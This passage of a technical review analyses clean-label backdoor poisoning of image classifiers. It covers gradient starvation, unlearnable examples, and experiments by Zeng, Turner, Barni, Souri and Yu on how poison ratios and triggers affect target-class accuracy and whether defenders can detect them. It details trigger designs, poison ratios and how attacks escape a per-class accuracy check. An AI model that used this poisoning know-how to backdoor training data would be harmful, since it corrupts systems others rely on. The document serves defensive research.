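The formula also suggests why the damage is much worse at 100% than at 25%. A clean bird continues to affect $w_n$ until the model can recognise it without the trigger. If some of the birds are clean, the natural weight therefore keeps rising, at about $1-\alpha$ times its normal speed. At $\alpha = 0.7$ it needs roughly three times as many passes through the data. At $\alpha = 1$ the weight nearly stops rising as soon as the model has learned the trigger.

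### Shortcut learning and gradient starvation

A "shortcut" is a simple rule that works on the training data but not on the real task. A trigger in every bird photograph provides an ideal shortcut. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" to describe how one feature can prevent a network from learning another.

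Their theorem concerns a class in which every example has one feature and only a share $\lambda$ also has a second. Both features are perfectly reliable signs of the class. If training stops once the model has confidence $1-\delta$ in every example, then its confidence in an example with only the rarer feature is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ and a required confidence of 99.99%, the limit is 72%. If every bird photograph had the trigger and a tenth of them showed a beak, a model could have near-total confidence on the whole training set but much lower confidence on a beak without the trigger.

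The same theorem helps to explain why the simplest clean-label attack fails. In that attack, the natural features are common and the trigger is rare, so learning the natural features keeps the model from learning the trigger well. With a trigger in 1% of the class, the limit on the model's confidence from the trigger alone is 52%, barely above chance. Making the poisoned images harder to recognise reduces this effect. The proof assumes a small network and two classes that are easy to separate, so these percentages are only illustrations.

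Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened all the dog photographs, darkened all the cat photographs and trained an ordinary deep network on the result. The network correctly classified 100% of test images altered in the same way but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing if the two classes are equally common. The training images still showed the animals' shapes and whiskers, but the network had learned to use brightness instead.

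*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the theory by proving that, when the learning of two features is linked, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained model's response to the weaker one. The formula for $w_n$ above has the same property. The proof covers two features, two classes and very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, but the paper also reports experiments outside those limits.

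In one of the paper's examples, a network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate them, the network ignored vertical position. Neither longer training nor several common methods for preventing overfitting changed this. More training is therefore unlikely to fix a model whose target class is completely poisoned. The paper proposes penalising large output scores instead. In the worked model, this would stop $p$ from getting so close to 1, so poisoned birds would continue to contribute to the natural weight.

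### Making one class unlearnable

The closest experiment to poisoning a whole class comes from research on privacy. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people publish photographs that would be useless for training a classifier. They kept the labels correct and added faint noise designed to make the training loss as small as possible, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from the image itself. There is no separate trigger because the noise acts as the shortcut.

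A ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images fell from about 95% to 19.9% when every training image had its own added noise, and to 16.4% when all images of a class shared the same noise. When only the bird images had shared noise, the model misclassified almost all clean test birds. Individual noise did somewhat less damage. The other nine classes were largely unaffected, and the model did not start to mistake other animals for birds. The extra errors were therefore in the confusion matrix's row for true birds, not in the column for images classified as birds.

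This resembles what Turner and colleagues found when they poisoned 100% of a class, but without adversarial perturbations or a backdoor trigger. A pattern that reliably predicts the class and is missing from the test images seems to be enough to make the model fail on them. However, the noise is a poor backdoor. Huang and colleagues had to add it to at least 80% of the training set to redirect about three quarters of test images to a chosen class.

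They also trained a face-recognition model on photographs of 10,575 people, after altering all the training photographs of 50 of them. The model recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean test photographs and everyone else in 86%, a difference of 70 points. If each person had the same number of test photographs, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.3 points.

The same model could still judge fairly well whether two photographs of those 50 people showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from clean photographs of thousands of other people. But it had mostly failed to learn which names went with those 50 faces.

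Two findings suggest that the altered images still contain the natural features and that the shortcut prevents the model from learning them. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which perturbs the images during training to make small pixel patterns unreliable, raised the accuracy of models trained on the fully altered CIFAR-10 to about 85%. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that estimates each class's shared noise pattern and removes it from the images, which let models learn from the data again.

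### A control that removes the images

If altered images contribute nothing to training, deleting them should lower accuracy as much as altering them does. Huang and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, with images chosen at random from all classes. The figures are accuracy on clean test images.

| Share of training set altered | Trained on all images, individual noise | Trained on all images, shared noise | Altered images deleted |
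|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95 | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 94.38 | 94.24 | 93.75 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.99 | 92.56 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 91.10 | 89.77 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 87.23 | 84.30 |
| 100% | 19.93 | 16.42 | n/a |

The approximation is close here. Accuracy stays within three points of what training on the clean images alone gives, and collapses when no clean images are left. The altered images help slightly, with 40,000 of them adding between 2.5 and 3 points at 80%. Judging by the other rows, about 4,000 more clean images would have had the same effect, so each altered image helped roughly a tenth as much as a clean one.

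The table also explains why accuracy is normal at a target-class ratio of 25%. Deleting a quarter of all images would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. If only the target class lost 1.5 points, overall accuracy would fall by 0.15 points, which is too little to notice.

### Where the approximation fails

The model learns natural features from a poisoned image until it has learned the trigger. Huang and colleagues saw this when they added an unlearnable "ship" class to CIFAR-100. Early in training, the model recognised 60% of clean ships, but by the end the class was unlearnable. They suspect that ships share features with other classes in the dataset.

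Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how useful a network's learned features are when every training image has been altered. They trained networks on eleven such datasets, froze everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a choice of class, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. An untrained network with random features reached 36% accuracy with the same procedure. Features learned from six of the eleven datasets scored at least 10 points higher.

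The results varied with the kind of noise. Random noise shared within each class gave 66.8%, but only when the team used a network saved early in training. Huang and colleagues' shared noise gave 34.1%, slightly worse than the untrained network. The assumption of "no useful images" is therefore nearly correct for some kinds of poison but too pessimistic for others.

More images will also remain useful if cropping sometimes removes the trigger, because the model then can't use it to predict the label. Turner and colleagues found that a trigger in one corner became essentially ineffective once data augmentation flipped and cropped the images. They had to put it in all four corners to make the attack work again.

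Finally, accuracy is not proportional to the number of useful images. In the table above, deleting 60% of the training set lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, because many photographs of birds resemble one another. A class can also benefit from features the model learned from other classes, as the face-recognition experiment showed.

### Separating the possible causes

When an attacker poisons most but not all of a class, the model's accuracy on that class could fall because of fewer useful examples, class imbalance, or misleading perturbations.

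Having fewer examples would lower accuracy even if every class shrank equally, and the deletion experiment measured this effect. Interpolating between its rows suggests that removing 70% of the images in every class would lower accuracy by seven or eight points.

Imbalance matters because the poisoned class competes with classes that have kept all their useful images. At a poisoning ratio of 70%, it has 1,500 useful images, while each of the other classes has 5,000. In the simplified setting of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the time needed to learn a class is inversely proportional to its share of the data, so the poisoned class would take about 3.3 times as long to learn as a full one. When a model cannot clearly classify an image as a bird or a plane, it will tend to predict the class that had more useful training images. In Gwilliam and colleagues' unpoisoned data, bird species with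 fewer training images also tended to have lower accuracy.

Training on an image with misleading perturbations could be worse than leaving the image out. If birds with cat-like features are labeled "bird", the model may learn to associate those features with birds. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues studied eleven datasets, one of which consists entirely of images with adversarial perturbations. Networks trained on it did worse than random guessing on clean images. They had learned real features but connected them to the wrong classes, so retraining the final layer raised their accuracy to 70%, the highest for any of the eleven datasets.

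The kind of error may help identify the cause. A model that has not learned the natural features of birds will classify birds as something else. A model that connects cat-like features with birds will also classify some cats as birds. Those errors lower accuracy on the cat class, which narrows the target-class accuracy gap. This effect may be weak when a trigger is present, because the model can predict the label from the trigger and rely less on the cat-like features.

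A researcher who knows which images are poisoned could separate the causes with two more training runs. The first would delete the poisoned images and leave the other classes alone, to measure the combined effect of losing examples and unbalancing the classes. The second would delete the same share of every class, to measure the effect of losing examples alone. If the poisoned model did worse on the target class than the model from the first run, the poisoned images would be doing harm beyond these two effects, and if it did better, they would still be helping the model learn the class. The comparison by Huang and colleagues corresponds to the second run, so it cannot show how much imbalance adds.

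### A theoretical limit on clean error

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved a limit on how badly a poisoned model can do on clean data. With high probability,

$$E_{\text{clean}} \;\leq\; \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,E_{\text{train}} \;+\; (\text{terms that shrink as } N \text{ grows}),$$

where $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the error rate on new clean examples, $E_{\text{train}}$ is the error rate on the poisoned training set, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The proof sets the poisoned images aside and applies standard learning theory to clean ones, much like the approximation above.

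The factor in front of the training error is 4 with no poison, 4.7 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 8.7 at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 12 at $\alpha = 0.8$, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. It stays finite if even a small share of the class remains clean, so a model that fits a large enough training set should then also do well on clean data. If the whole class is poisoned, the theorem gives no guarantee. This is consistent with the failure Turner and colleagues observed but does not prove that it must happen, because an upper limit on error does not determine the actual error.

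The limit is also of little practical use for predicting a gap. It applies to overall error, so a limit for one class in ten would have to be ten times as large. The additional terms are a bigger problem. One of them is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{mW^2D^2}{N(1-\alpha)^2}}$$

for a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ with $m$ classes. With ten classes, 50,000 images, a width of 512 and a depth of 18, this is about 130 even without poison. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so unless the unspecified constant in front is very small, the theorem says nothing about a network of that size trained on CIFAR-10.

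Yu and colleagues ran more informative experiments. They poisoned between 1,000 and 4,000 of the 5,000 training images in CIFAR-10's plane class, using nine triggers that ranged from random noise to blends with other images. Their clean model scored 94% on the class and 93% overall. With 4,000 images poisoned, target-class accuracy was between 87% and 89%, and overall accuracy was between 88% and 90%. Target-class accuracy therefore fell only one to three points more than overall accuracy, although the published figures are rounded to whole percentages.

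So a class can be 80% poisoned and still show hardly any gap. Perhaps 1,000 clean images of planes are enough when the model can also learn from 45,000 images of other things. Or perhaps the poisoned images, many only lightly altered, still helped the model learn what a plane looks like. Retraining without the 4,000 poisoned images would show which explanation is right.

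## Seventy per cent of the class poisoned: the experiment behind the claim

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of a class and found an accuracy gap that they thought would reveal the attack. Their case for checking accuracy class by class rests mainly on that experiment. Two years later, Yu and colleagues poisoned 80% of a class and found hardly any gap.

### The case for a third metric

Zeng and colleagues wanted papers to report target-class accuracy as a third metric because it exposes inefficient attacks, which have to alter a large share of the target class. In their view, a clean-label attack succeeds only if target-class accuracy, overall accuracy and attack success rate are all high for a given amount of poison and a given limit on how much each image may change.

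This argument is about efficiency, and it implies a problem only for attacks that need a lot of poison. But Zeng and colleagues wrote that existing clean-label attacks "all suffer from this drawback". Their own attack, Narcissus, needs to poison only 0.5% of the class, so it does better on the new metric than its rivals.

The claim and the experiment's figures appear in the version that Zeng and colleagues released in 2022. They published a refereed version in November 2023 at ACM CCS, a computer-security conference. In its abstract, they softened the statement that older attacks "crucially" depend on access to the whole training set, changing "crucially" to "largely". The change does not affect the claim, because neither abstract mentions target-class accuracy.

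### The poison-ratio sweep

Zeng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with random crops and flips and with "bird" as the target class. They varied the target-class poison ratio and measured target-class accuracy and attack success rate. Besides Narcissus, they tested BadNets, which adds a patch to an image, and Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Both are dirty-label attacks, so they adapted them by poisoning bird images and keeping the correct label. They also tested the adversarial-perturbation version of Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack.

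None of the three attacks worked well when less than 1% of the class was poisoned. With 25 altered bird images (0.5% of the class), they succeeded between 1.4% and 3.2% of the time. Success rose gradually with the ratio, and at 70%, or 3,500 of the 5,000 bird images, all three attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. At that ratio, target-class accuracy had fallen from 94% to around 85%, while accuracy on each of the other nine classes was still above 89%.

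The gap was therefore at least 4 points and probably much larger. In the clean model, the other nine classes averaged 95.8%. If the poison left that average unchanged, the gap grew from 2.2 points to about 10.8. Overall accuracy would have fallen by about 0.9 points, from 95.6% to 94.7%. The BadNets model with just 25 altered bird images scored lower, at 94.3%, so the overall figure would not have stood out.

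The fall is close to the seven or eight points that the deletion experiment by Huang and colleagues suggested for removing 70% of every class. One might expect a loss of about nine points if the model learned almost nothing from the poisoned birds and the imbalance between classes did a little extra harm. All three attacks reduced the class's accuracy to about the same level, although only the label-consistent attack adds misleading perturbations. The perturbations therefore probably did little damage of their own, but "around 85%" is too rough to rule out a difference of a point or so.

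Poisoning 70% of a class does not always lower accuracy on it by nine points, however. Yu and colleagues' models had fewer clean images of the target class but lost only five to seven points on it. Their target was planes, which clean models usually classify more accurately than birds, and this may explain part of the difference.

### Could chance explain the fall?

With 1,000 test images per class, the standard errors at 94% and 85% accuracy are 0.75 and 1.13 points. Compared with a clean reference model, the fall is

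$$\frac{94-85}{\sqrt{0.75^2+1.13^2}} \approx 6.6$$

standard errors, well above the 2.58 that a defender checking ten classes needs. Rounding makes little difference. The clean model's exact score was 93.6%, and even if the poisoned models had scored 86%, the fall would be 5.7 standard errors.

Ordinary variation between training runs is also far too small to explain the fall. Even in the CIFAR-10 class that Zhuang and colleagues found most variable, two clean runs would typically differ by about one point, and the 12-point differences that Pham and colleagues reported were extreme cases. Zeng and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs but do not say whether they repeated the sweep. Still, three different attacks lowered accuracy in the same class by about the same amount, which is unlikely to be chance.

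All of this assumes that the defender has a clean reference model. The evidence is much weaker for the simpler check that Zeng and colleagues had in mind, which uses only the suspect model. Accuracy on birds was about 4 points below that of the next-worst class, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors (the standard error is 1.5 points).

Whether 2.7 standard errors is enough depends on how the defender chose the comparison. The threshold is 2.58 for a defender who planned to check each of ten classes for a drop, and 2.81 for one who would have reacted to a difference in either direction. It rises to about 3.3 for one who picks out the two lowest classes after seeing the results, because that amounts to choosing from 45 possible pairs. Rounding also matters more here, because the result would be 2.0 standard errors if accuracy on birds were 86% and 3.3 if it were 84%.

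A larger test set could show whether accuracy really differs between the two classes, but not whether anyone had poisoned the data. In the clean model that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, accuracy on cats was 4.9 points below accuracy on dogs, the next-worst class. Judged by this gap, the clean model looks slightly more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

The order of the classes by accuracy is more useful. Cats tend to be the hardest class for clean CIFAR-10 models, and in the 200-epoch model of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, birds scored 3.7 points higher than cats. Cats were probably also the next-worst class in the poisoned models, in which case birds had gone from a few points above cats to about 4 points below. A defender who knew the usual order would have good reason to inspect the bird images.

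That clue depends on the dataset being well studied and on which class is targeted. Birds are already among the harder classes. If accuracy on an easy class such as cars fell by 9 points instead, the bottom of the accuracy ranking would look almost normal.

The deletion experiment also gives a rough idea of how little poison a defender with a reference model could still detect. With 1,000 test images per class and ten classes to check, the defender needs accuracy to fall by about 4.2 points, or about 2.9 with a paired test. If accuracy on the poisoned class fell as it did when Huang and colleagues deleted images, it would fall that far at poisoning ratios of about 53% and 44%, respectively. Imbalance between the classes could lower both ratios, and any benefit from the poisoned images would raise them.

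The check is weakest where an attacker could most easily poison 70% of a class. Few people could control 3,500 of 5,000 bird photographs collected from many sources. But Zeng and colleagues describe a face-recognition dataset built from photographs that users supply of themselves, where a dishonest user could alter an entire class. PubFig, the face dataset in their experiments, has about 150 training images per person but so few test images that a 9-point fall would mean only about three more mistakes. A defender could not reliably detect so small a change, even in a class already under suspicion.

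### Which attacks the claim covers

Only one of the three older attacks in the sweep, the label-consistent attack, was designed as a clean-label method. Turner and colleagues had already found that BadNets mostly fails with correct labels, so the adapted attacks unsurprisingly need an extreme amount of poison. This is weak evidence about attacks designed to keep the labels correct.

The sweep left out two one-to-one attacks, in which the trigger works only on images from a single source class that the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues tested both elsewhere in the paper, but they limited the sweep to attacks whose trigger works on images from every class except the target.

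*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that starts with an image of the target class. The attacker changes each pixel slightly until a pretrained network's internal features for the image resemble those of a source-class image with the trigger. The altered image still looks like the target class and doesn't contain the trigger. The victim takes the same pretrained network, adds the altered images to the training data and retrains only the final layer.

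In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained models to tell two ImageNet classes apart, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones of the target class. They describe this as about 12.5% of the target data, but it is 11% of all 900 images. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 43.7% on source images with the trigger, and from 99.3% to 98.2% on clean images. If both classes had equally many test images and the source class lost nothing, the target class lost about 2.2 points. The loss may instead have fallen on the source class, because the poisoned images shift the boundary between the classes so that more source-like images count as the target, which could include some clean source images.

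A sweep like the one on CIFAR-10 would not have been a fair test of this attack, because the attack relies on a pretrained network that barely changes. When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one, the attack became weaker. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Sleeper Agent* as ineffective against networks trained from scratch, like those in the sweep.

Their own attack, the other one missing from the sweep, does work on such networks. The attacker alters target-class images so that training on them changes the model in nearly the same direction as training on triggered source images labelled as the target class. To strengthen the attack, the attacker picks the images that most influence training and retrains a practice model several times while altering them. Again, the trigger never appears in the training data.

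Souri and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, which is 10% of the target class. The trigger then worked on 85% of source-class test images with a ResNet-18. Overall accuracy fell from 92.31% to 92.16%, and source-class accuracy fell from 92.36% to 91.50%. They did not report target-class accuracy, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. An overall fall of 0.15 points means that the changes in the ten classes add up to a fall of 1.5 points, of which the source class accounts for 0.86. If the other eight classes did not change, the target class lost about 0.6 points. The same calculation gives about 0.8 points for MobileNetV2 and 1.8 for VGG11. The uncertainty in the averages is about as large as these estimates, but they give no sign of a 9-point fall.

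Zeng and colleagues measured target-class accuracy for both attacks on CIFAR-10, with 25 altered birds. The poisoned models scored 93.6% and 93.8% on birds, compared with 93.6% for the clean model. The attacks hardly worked with so few altered images, and their success rates were 5% and 6%. So the paper contains no case in which either attack both succeeded and lowered accuracy on the target class.

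It is also unclear whether a higher poisoning ratio would damage the class in the same way. A hidden-trigger attack changes each image slightly differently, and the model may find those changes harder to use as a shortcut than a trigger shared by every poisoned bird image.

The sweep also covered only one dataset and one target class, which is too narrow to support the word "all". In it, three attacks that put a trigger into the training images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 birds by about nine points when they altered 70% of the class.

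### Six per cent or seventy

Even the label-consistent attack may not need 70% of the class to be poisoned. Turner and colleagues reported that it succeeded with about 300 poisoned images, or 6% of the class.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Zeng and colleagues summarised their results. All three attacks had passed 90% success by the time 70% of the class was poisoned, but the label-consistent attack may have passed it at a lower percentage than the other two. The two teams agree about low poisoning rates, since Turner and colleagues also found that 75 images were too few once they made the trigger faint. How well the attack works between 6% and 70% is still in question, and the two teams tested it under different conditions.

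| | Turner and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small ResNet | ResNet-18 |
| Overall accuracy without an attack | About 92% | 95.6% |
| Target classes | All ten | Birds |
| Data augmentation | Crops and flips | Crops and flips |
| Trigger strength in training (maximum 255) | 16 | 16 |
| Trigger strength in testing | 16 or 255 | 255 |
| Trigger position | All four corners | Not stated |
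| Limit on the adversarial perturbation | Total length of 300 | Not stated separately |
| Reported success | With at least 300 images (6%) | Above 90% with 3,500 images (70%) |

Trigger strength cannot explain the difference, because both teams used a faint trigger in training and a fully visible one in testing. Making the trigger fully visible helps the attack a great deal. In tests by Turner and colleagues, whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the fully visible one worked almost every time.

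The position of the trigger could explain it, because cropping and flipping stop a trigger in a single corner from working. Turner and colleagues found that cropping and flipping made the attack more successful when the trigger was in all four corners. Zeng and colleagues used code released by Turner's group and say they followed the original paper, so they may well have used four corners. If they used only one, they tested a version that Turner's group already knew to be weak against cropping and flipping.

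The perturbations may also have differed. Turner and colleagues limited the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Zeng and colleagues list only a limit of 16 levels on any single value. If that limit covered the perturbation as well as the trigger, it was not necessarily stricter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 16 gives a length of

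$$16\sqrt{3072} \approx 887,$$

almost three times the limit of 300. On the other hand, the total-length limit allows much larger changes to a few values, so the two kinds of perturbation could look quite different to the model.

The choice of class and network could matter too. In the original experiments, the attack worked much better on some classes than on others, and birds may be a difficult target. A more accurate network might also recognise the distorted birds by their natural features and rely less on the trigger.

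Souri and colleagues offer some outside support for the less favourable result. They write that the label-consistent attack fails when the trigger is too faint to notice, and they cite a separate benchmark study as well as the original paper. But Turner and colleagues were presenting their own attack, and the Zeng and Souri teams were each presenting a rival to it, so all three teams had a reason to prefer the result they reported.

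If 6% is enough, the label-consistent attack need not have the drawback. The deletion experiment suggests that losing 6% of one class should lower its accuracy by less than half a point, which even a paired test on 1,000 bird images could not reliably detect. Someone could settle this by running the four-corner version against a ResNet-18 at several ratios between 6% and 70%, for more than one target class, and publishing the success rate and target-class accuracy at each ratio.

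## Twenty to forty per cent poisoned: successful attacks with little or no gap

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), at the University of Siena, described a clean-label attack that needs far less than 70% of a class three years before Zeng and colleagues made their claim. In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, they added a faint pattern to 20% to 40% of one class's training images, and their models still did well on ordinary images. Zeng and colleagues did not include this attack in their sweep.

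### Sufficient but not necessary

This attack adds a pattern $v$ to some of the target class's training images without distorting them first, as in the simple attack that mostly failed for Turner and colleagues. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model.

Barni and colleagues explained early on that the network doesn't learn the pattern if the poisoned share is too small, but if the share is too large, it relies on the pattern, fails to learn the class's real features and does badly on ordinary images. The pattern should therefore be sufficient for the target class but not necessary.

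Suppose the target class is the handwritten digit 3. The attacker's pattern is sufficient if the model classifies a 7 with the pattern as a 3, and necessary if the model fails to recognise a 3 without it. If very few of the training 3s are altered, the pattern is neither, and the attack fails. If all of them are altered, it can become both, as happened when Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class. The attacker wants the pattern to be sufficient but not necessary, so that the model still recognises an ordinary 3.

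Attack success rate measures how often the pattern is enough to make the model predict the target class. A fall in target-class accuracy shows that the model has come to rely partly on the pattern to recognise that class. An attack can succeed without this fall if enough clean images remain for the model to learn the class.

### Handwritten digits

The team's main tests used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with about 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images per digit. The pattern was a ramp that gradually brightens the image from left to right:

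$$v(i,j) = \frac{j\,\Delta}{m},$$

where $i$ is the row, $j$ is the column, $m$ is the number of columns and $\Delta$ is the strength. In training, the strength was 30 on a brightness scale that runs to 255, which is hard to see on MNIST's dark background. An attacker can use a stronger ramp on test images without making the training images any more suspicious.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for a test ramp of strength 30 and the second for strength 60.

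| Target digit | 20% of class altered | 30% of class altered | 40% of class altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 / 91 | 71 / 88 | 85 / 96 |
| 4 | 23 / 34 | 67 / 86 | 69 / 88 |
| 7 | 28 / 45 | 49 / 77 | 70 / 86 |
| 9 | 67 / 86 | 73 / 88 | 91 / 99 |

Poisoning more of the class usually made the attack more successful, but the digit mattered too. Altering 20% of the class was enough for a fairly successful attack on 2 but not on 4. Below 20%, success fell quickly. Barni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lot of poisoned data, since dirty-label attacks can work with 1% to 4% of the data.

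The network scored about 99% without an attack and more than 97% on ordinary digits in all of these tests. It still classified ordinary digits correctly when two digits were attacked at once, with the ramp used for 5 and a triangle-shaped pattern for 9.

### Traffic signs

The second set of tests used the 16 most common classes of a German traffic-sign dataset, GTSRB, with about 1,000 training images and 450 test images per class. The network was LeNet-5, a small, early design. A ramp is hard for a network to detect in photographs with a lot of texture, so the team used a sine wave instead:

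$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right).$$

With $f = 6$ and $\Delta = 20$, this adds six faint cycles of light and dark vertical stripes. The team altered 20% of the target class, or about 200 images.

The attack was less reliable here. Depending on the strength of the test signal, success ranged from 73% to 83% for one speed-limit sign, 39% to 87% for another, 52% to 93% for a prohibition sign and 26% to 78% for a danger sign. These figures overstate the attack's overall success, because they are averages over only the seven most vulnerable of the 15 other classes. If the attack never worked on the remaining eight, the 93% would fall to 43% across all 15. Altering more than 20% of the class did not help much, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

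Accuracy on ordinary images was above 95% for every class, compared with about 98% overall for a network trained without an attack.

### How large a gap could these figures hide?

The traffic-sign result is more informative because it covers every class. The target class scored more than 95%, so the gap was below 5 points, or below 3 if the other classes averaged 98%. This rules out a gap like the one Zeng and colleagues found for birds, but not a small one. A 3-point fall would mean about 14 more errors among 450 images. That is about 2.5 standard errors, slightly less than the 2.7 that a defender checking 16 classes would need.

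The MNIST figure is harder to interpret because Barni and colleagues do not say whether the 97% limit applies to each digit or to overall accuracy. If it applies to each digit and the other nine stayed at 99%, the gap was below 2 points. If it applies to overall accuracy, the target digit could have fallen to 79% while the others stayed at 99%, a gap of 20 points. Such a large fall seems unlikely, because they published class-by-class results for one case, with 30% of the 3s altered, and described the classification as nearly perfect.

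Even a 2-point gap could be detectable on MNIST, because clean models make so few errors. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% would triple the errors, from 10 to 30 per 1,000 images. That drop is about 3.2 standard errors, more than a defender with a reference model would need to detect it when checking ten classes. So we cannot conclude from the published figures that the attack would escape a per-class check.

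Attacking two classes at once would not hide much either. If both lose $d$ points, each lowers the average with which the defender compares the other, so each gap grows by

$$d\,\frac{k-2}{k-1}$$

instead of $d$. With ten classes, that is still 89% of the loss.

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023), a later paper from the same group, uses a looser standard. It tests ratios of up to 55% and counts an attack as successful only if it works more than 90% of the time and overall accuracy is within one point of a clean model's. One of its datasets, Fashion-MNIST, has ten classes of equal size, so a one-point overall loss could come from a ten-point loss in the target class alone.

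Guo and colleagues also define poisoning as adding altered images to the clean training set, while the 2019 attack replaces clean images with altered ones. If Guo and colleagues followed their own definition in their experiments, the target class kept all its clean images, so there would be little reason to expect a gap.

### The same attack on CIFAR-10

Other researchers call the attack SIG, short for "signal", and often use the sine-wave version to test defences on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports results with 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set poisoned, or 10%, 50% and 100% of the target class. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard test suite for backdoor research, gives an accuracy of 93.65% for the same type of network trained without an attack. The last column shows the estimated drop in target-class accuracy,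 assuming that accuracy on the other nine classes did not change.

| Target-class poison ratio | Attack success rate | Overall clean accuracy | Estimated loss in target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.68% | 93.68% | None |
| 50% | 95.06% | 93.29% | 3.6 points |
| 100% | 97.87% | 84.49% | 91.6 points |

When the whole class was poisoned, the model seems to have misclassified nearly every ordinary image from that class. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports almost the same overall accuracy, 84.48%. This matches what Turner and colleagues found, although SIG does not use adversarial perturbations.

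The estimate at 50% is much less certain. In Jordan's experiments, two clean runs typically differed by about 0.2 points in overall accuracy, which would change the estimate by 2 points. A comparison between models from two different papers may be even less exact.

Results at 80% are no clearer. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) added the sine wave to 80% of CIFAR-10's plane images. The attack succeeded 94.26% of the time, and overall accuracy was 93.64%. In the same paper, a model with a different, dirty-label backdoor reached 94.82% accuracy. The plane class could have lost about 12 points if a clean model would also have reached 94.82%, but it may have lost nothing if a clean model would have reached only 93.64%.

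None of these papers gives target-class accuracy for SIG. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it compares every class's accuracy before and after attempts to remove a backdoor, so it measures damage from the repair rather than from the poison. In one SIG test, the repair changed overall accuracy by only 0.01 points but lowered the worst-affected class's accuracy by 1.47 points.

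Better data should be easy to obtain, because the *BackdoorBench* software can produce a confusion matrix and its website offers trained models for download. But the five standard poisoning ratios in *BackdoorBench* correspond to 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of a CIFAR-10 class, so none falls in the range that Barni and colleagues used.

Yu and colleagues published per-class results in that range for triggers other than the sine wave. The table averages their figures for nine triggers on CIFAR-10's plane class.

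| Share of planes altered | Overall accuracy | Plane accuracy | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 94 | −1.1 | n/a |
| 20% | 91.4 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 90.8 | 90.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 90.2 | 89.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 89.4 | 88.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

At 40%, plane accuracy was 3.3 points below the clean model's, but the other classes also lost about 2 points, so the gap grew by only 1.2. Because Yu and colleagues rounded the clean model's scores, every value in the last column could be off by about a point. They don't report attack success for these models, but their own trigger succeeded 93% of the time with 10% of the class altered, so a working backdoor at 20% to 40% is plausible.

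### Why easy tasks should tolerate more poison

A handwritten 3 is easy to recognise because most people write it in much the same way, with two curves open to the left. The ramp leaves these strokes intact. After an attacker alters 40% of the 3s, the network still has about 3,600 clean ones, which probably include nearly every common way of writing the digit. Photographs of birds vary much more in species, pose and background, so each altered photograph is more likely to contain something the others do not.

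A given proportional increase in errors also lowers accuracy less on easy tasks, where the error rate starts low. In the deletion experiment by Huang and colleagues, removing 40% of CIFAR-10's training images raised the error rate by nearly half. The same proportional increase on MNIST would raise it from about 1% to 1.5%. Removing 20% raised the CIFAR-10 error rate by about a quarter, which for traffic signs would mean an increase from 2% to 2.5%. Losses of half a percentage point would fit easily within the limits that Barni and colleagues reported. This is only a rough guide, since error rates on different datasets may not grow by the same proportion.

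Research on class imbalance offers some indirect support. *On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity* (2021) trained networks to separate pairs of classes in which the smaller class made up between 2.5% and 50% of the data. For some of the easiest pairs in Fashion-MNIST, the imbalance made virtually no difference. Altering 40% of the images of one MNIST digit creates a much milder imbalance, leaving 3,600 clean images of that digit against about 6,000 of any other.

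Easily learned features can also make the attack harder, because a network that already recognises a 3 by its strokes is less likely to learn the ramp. This may be why the ramp attack required poisoning 20% to 40% of an MNIST class, while the sine wave attack worked 79% of the time with 10% of a CIFAR-10 class poisoned, although the patterns and networks also differed.

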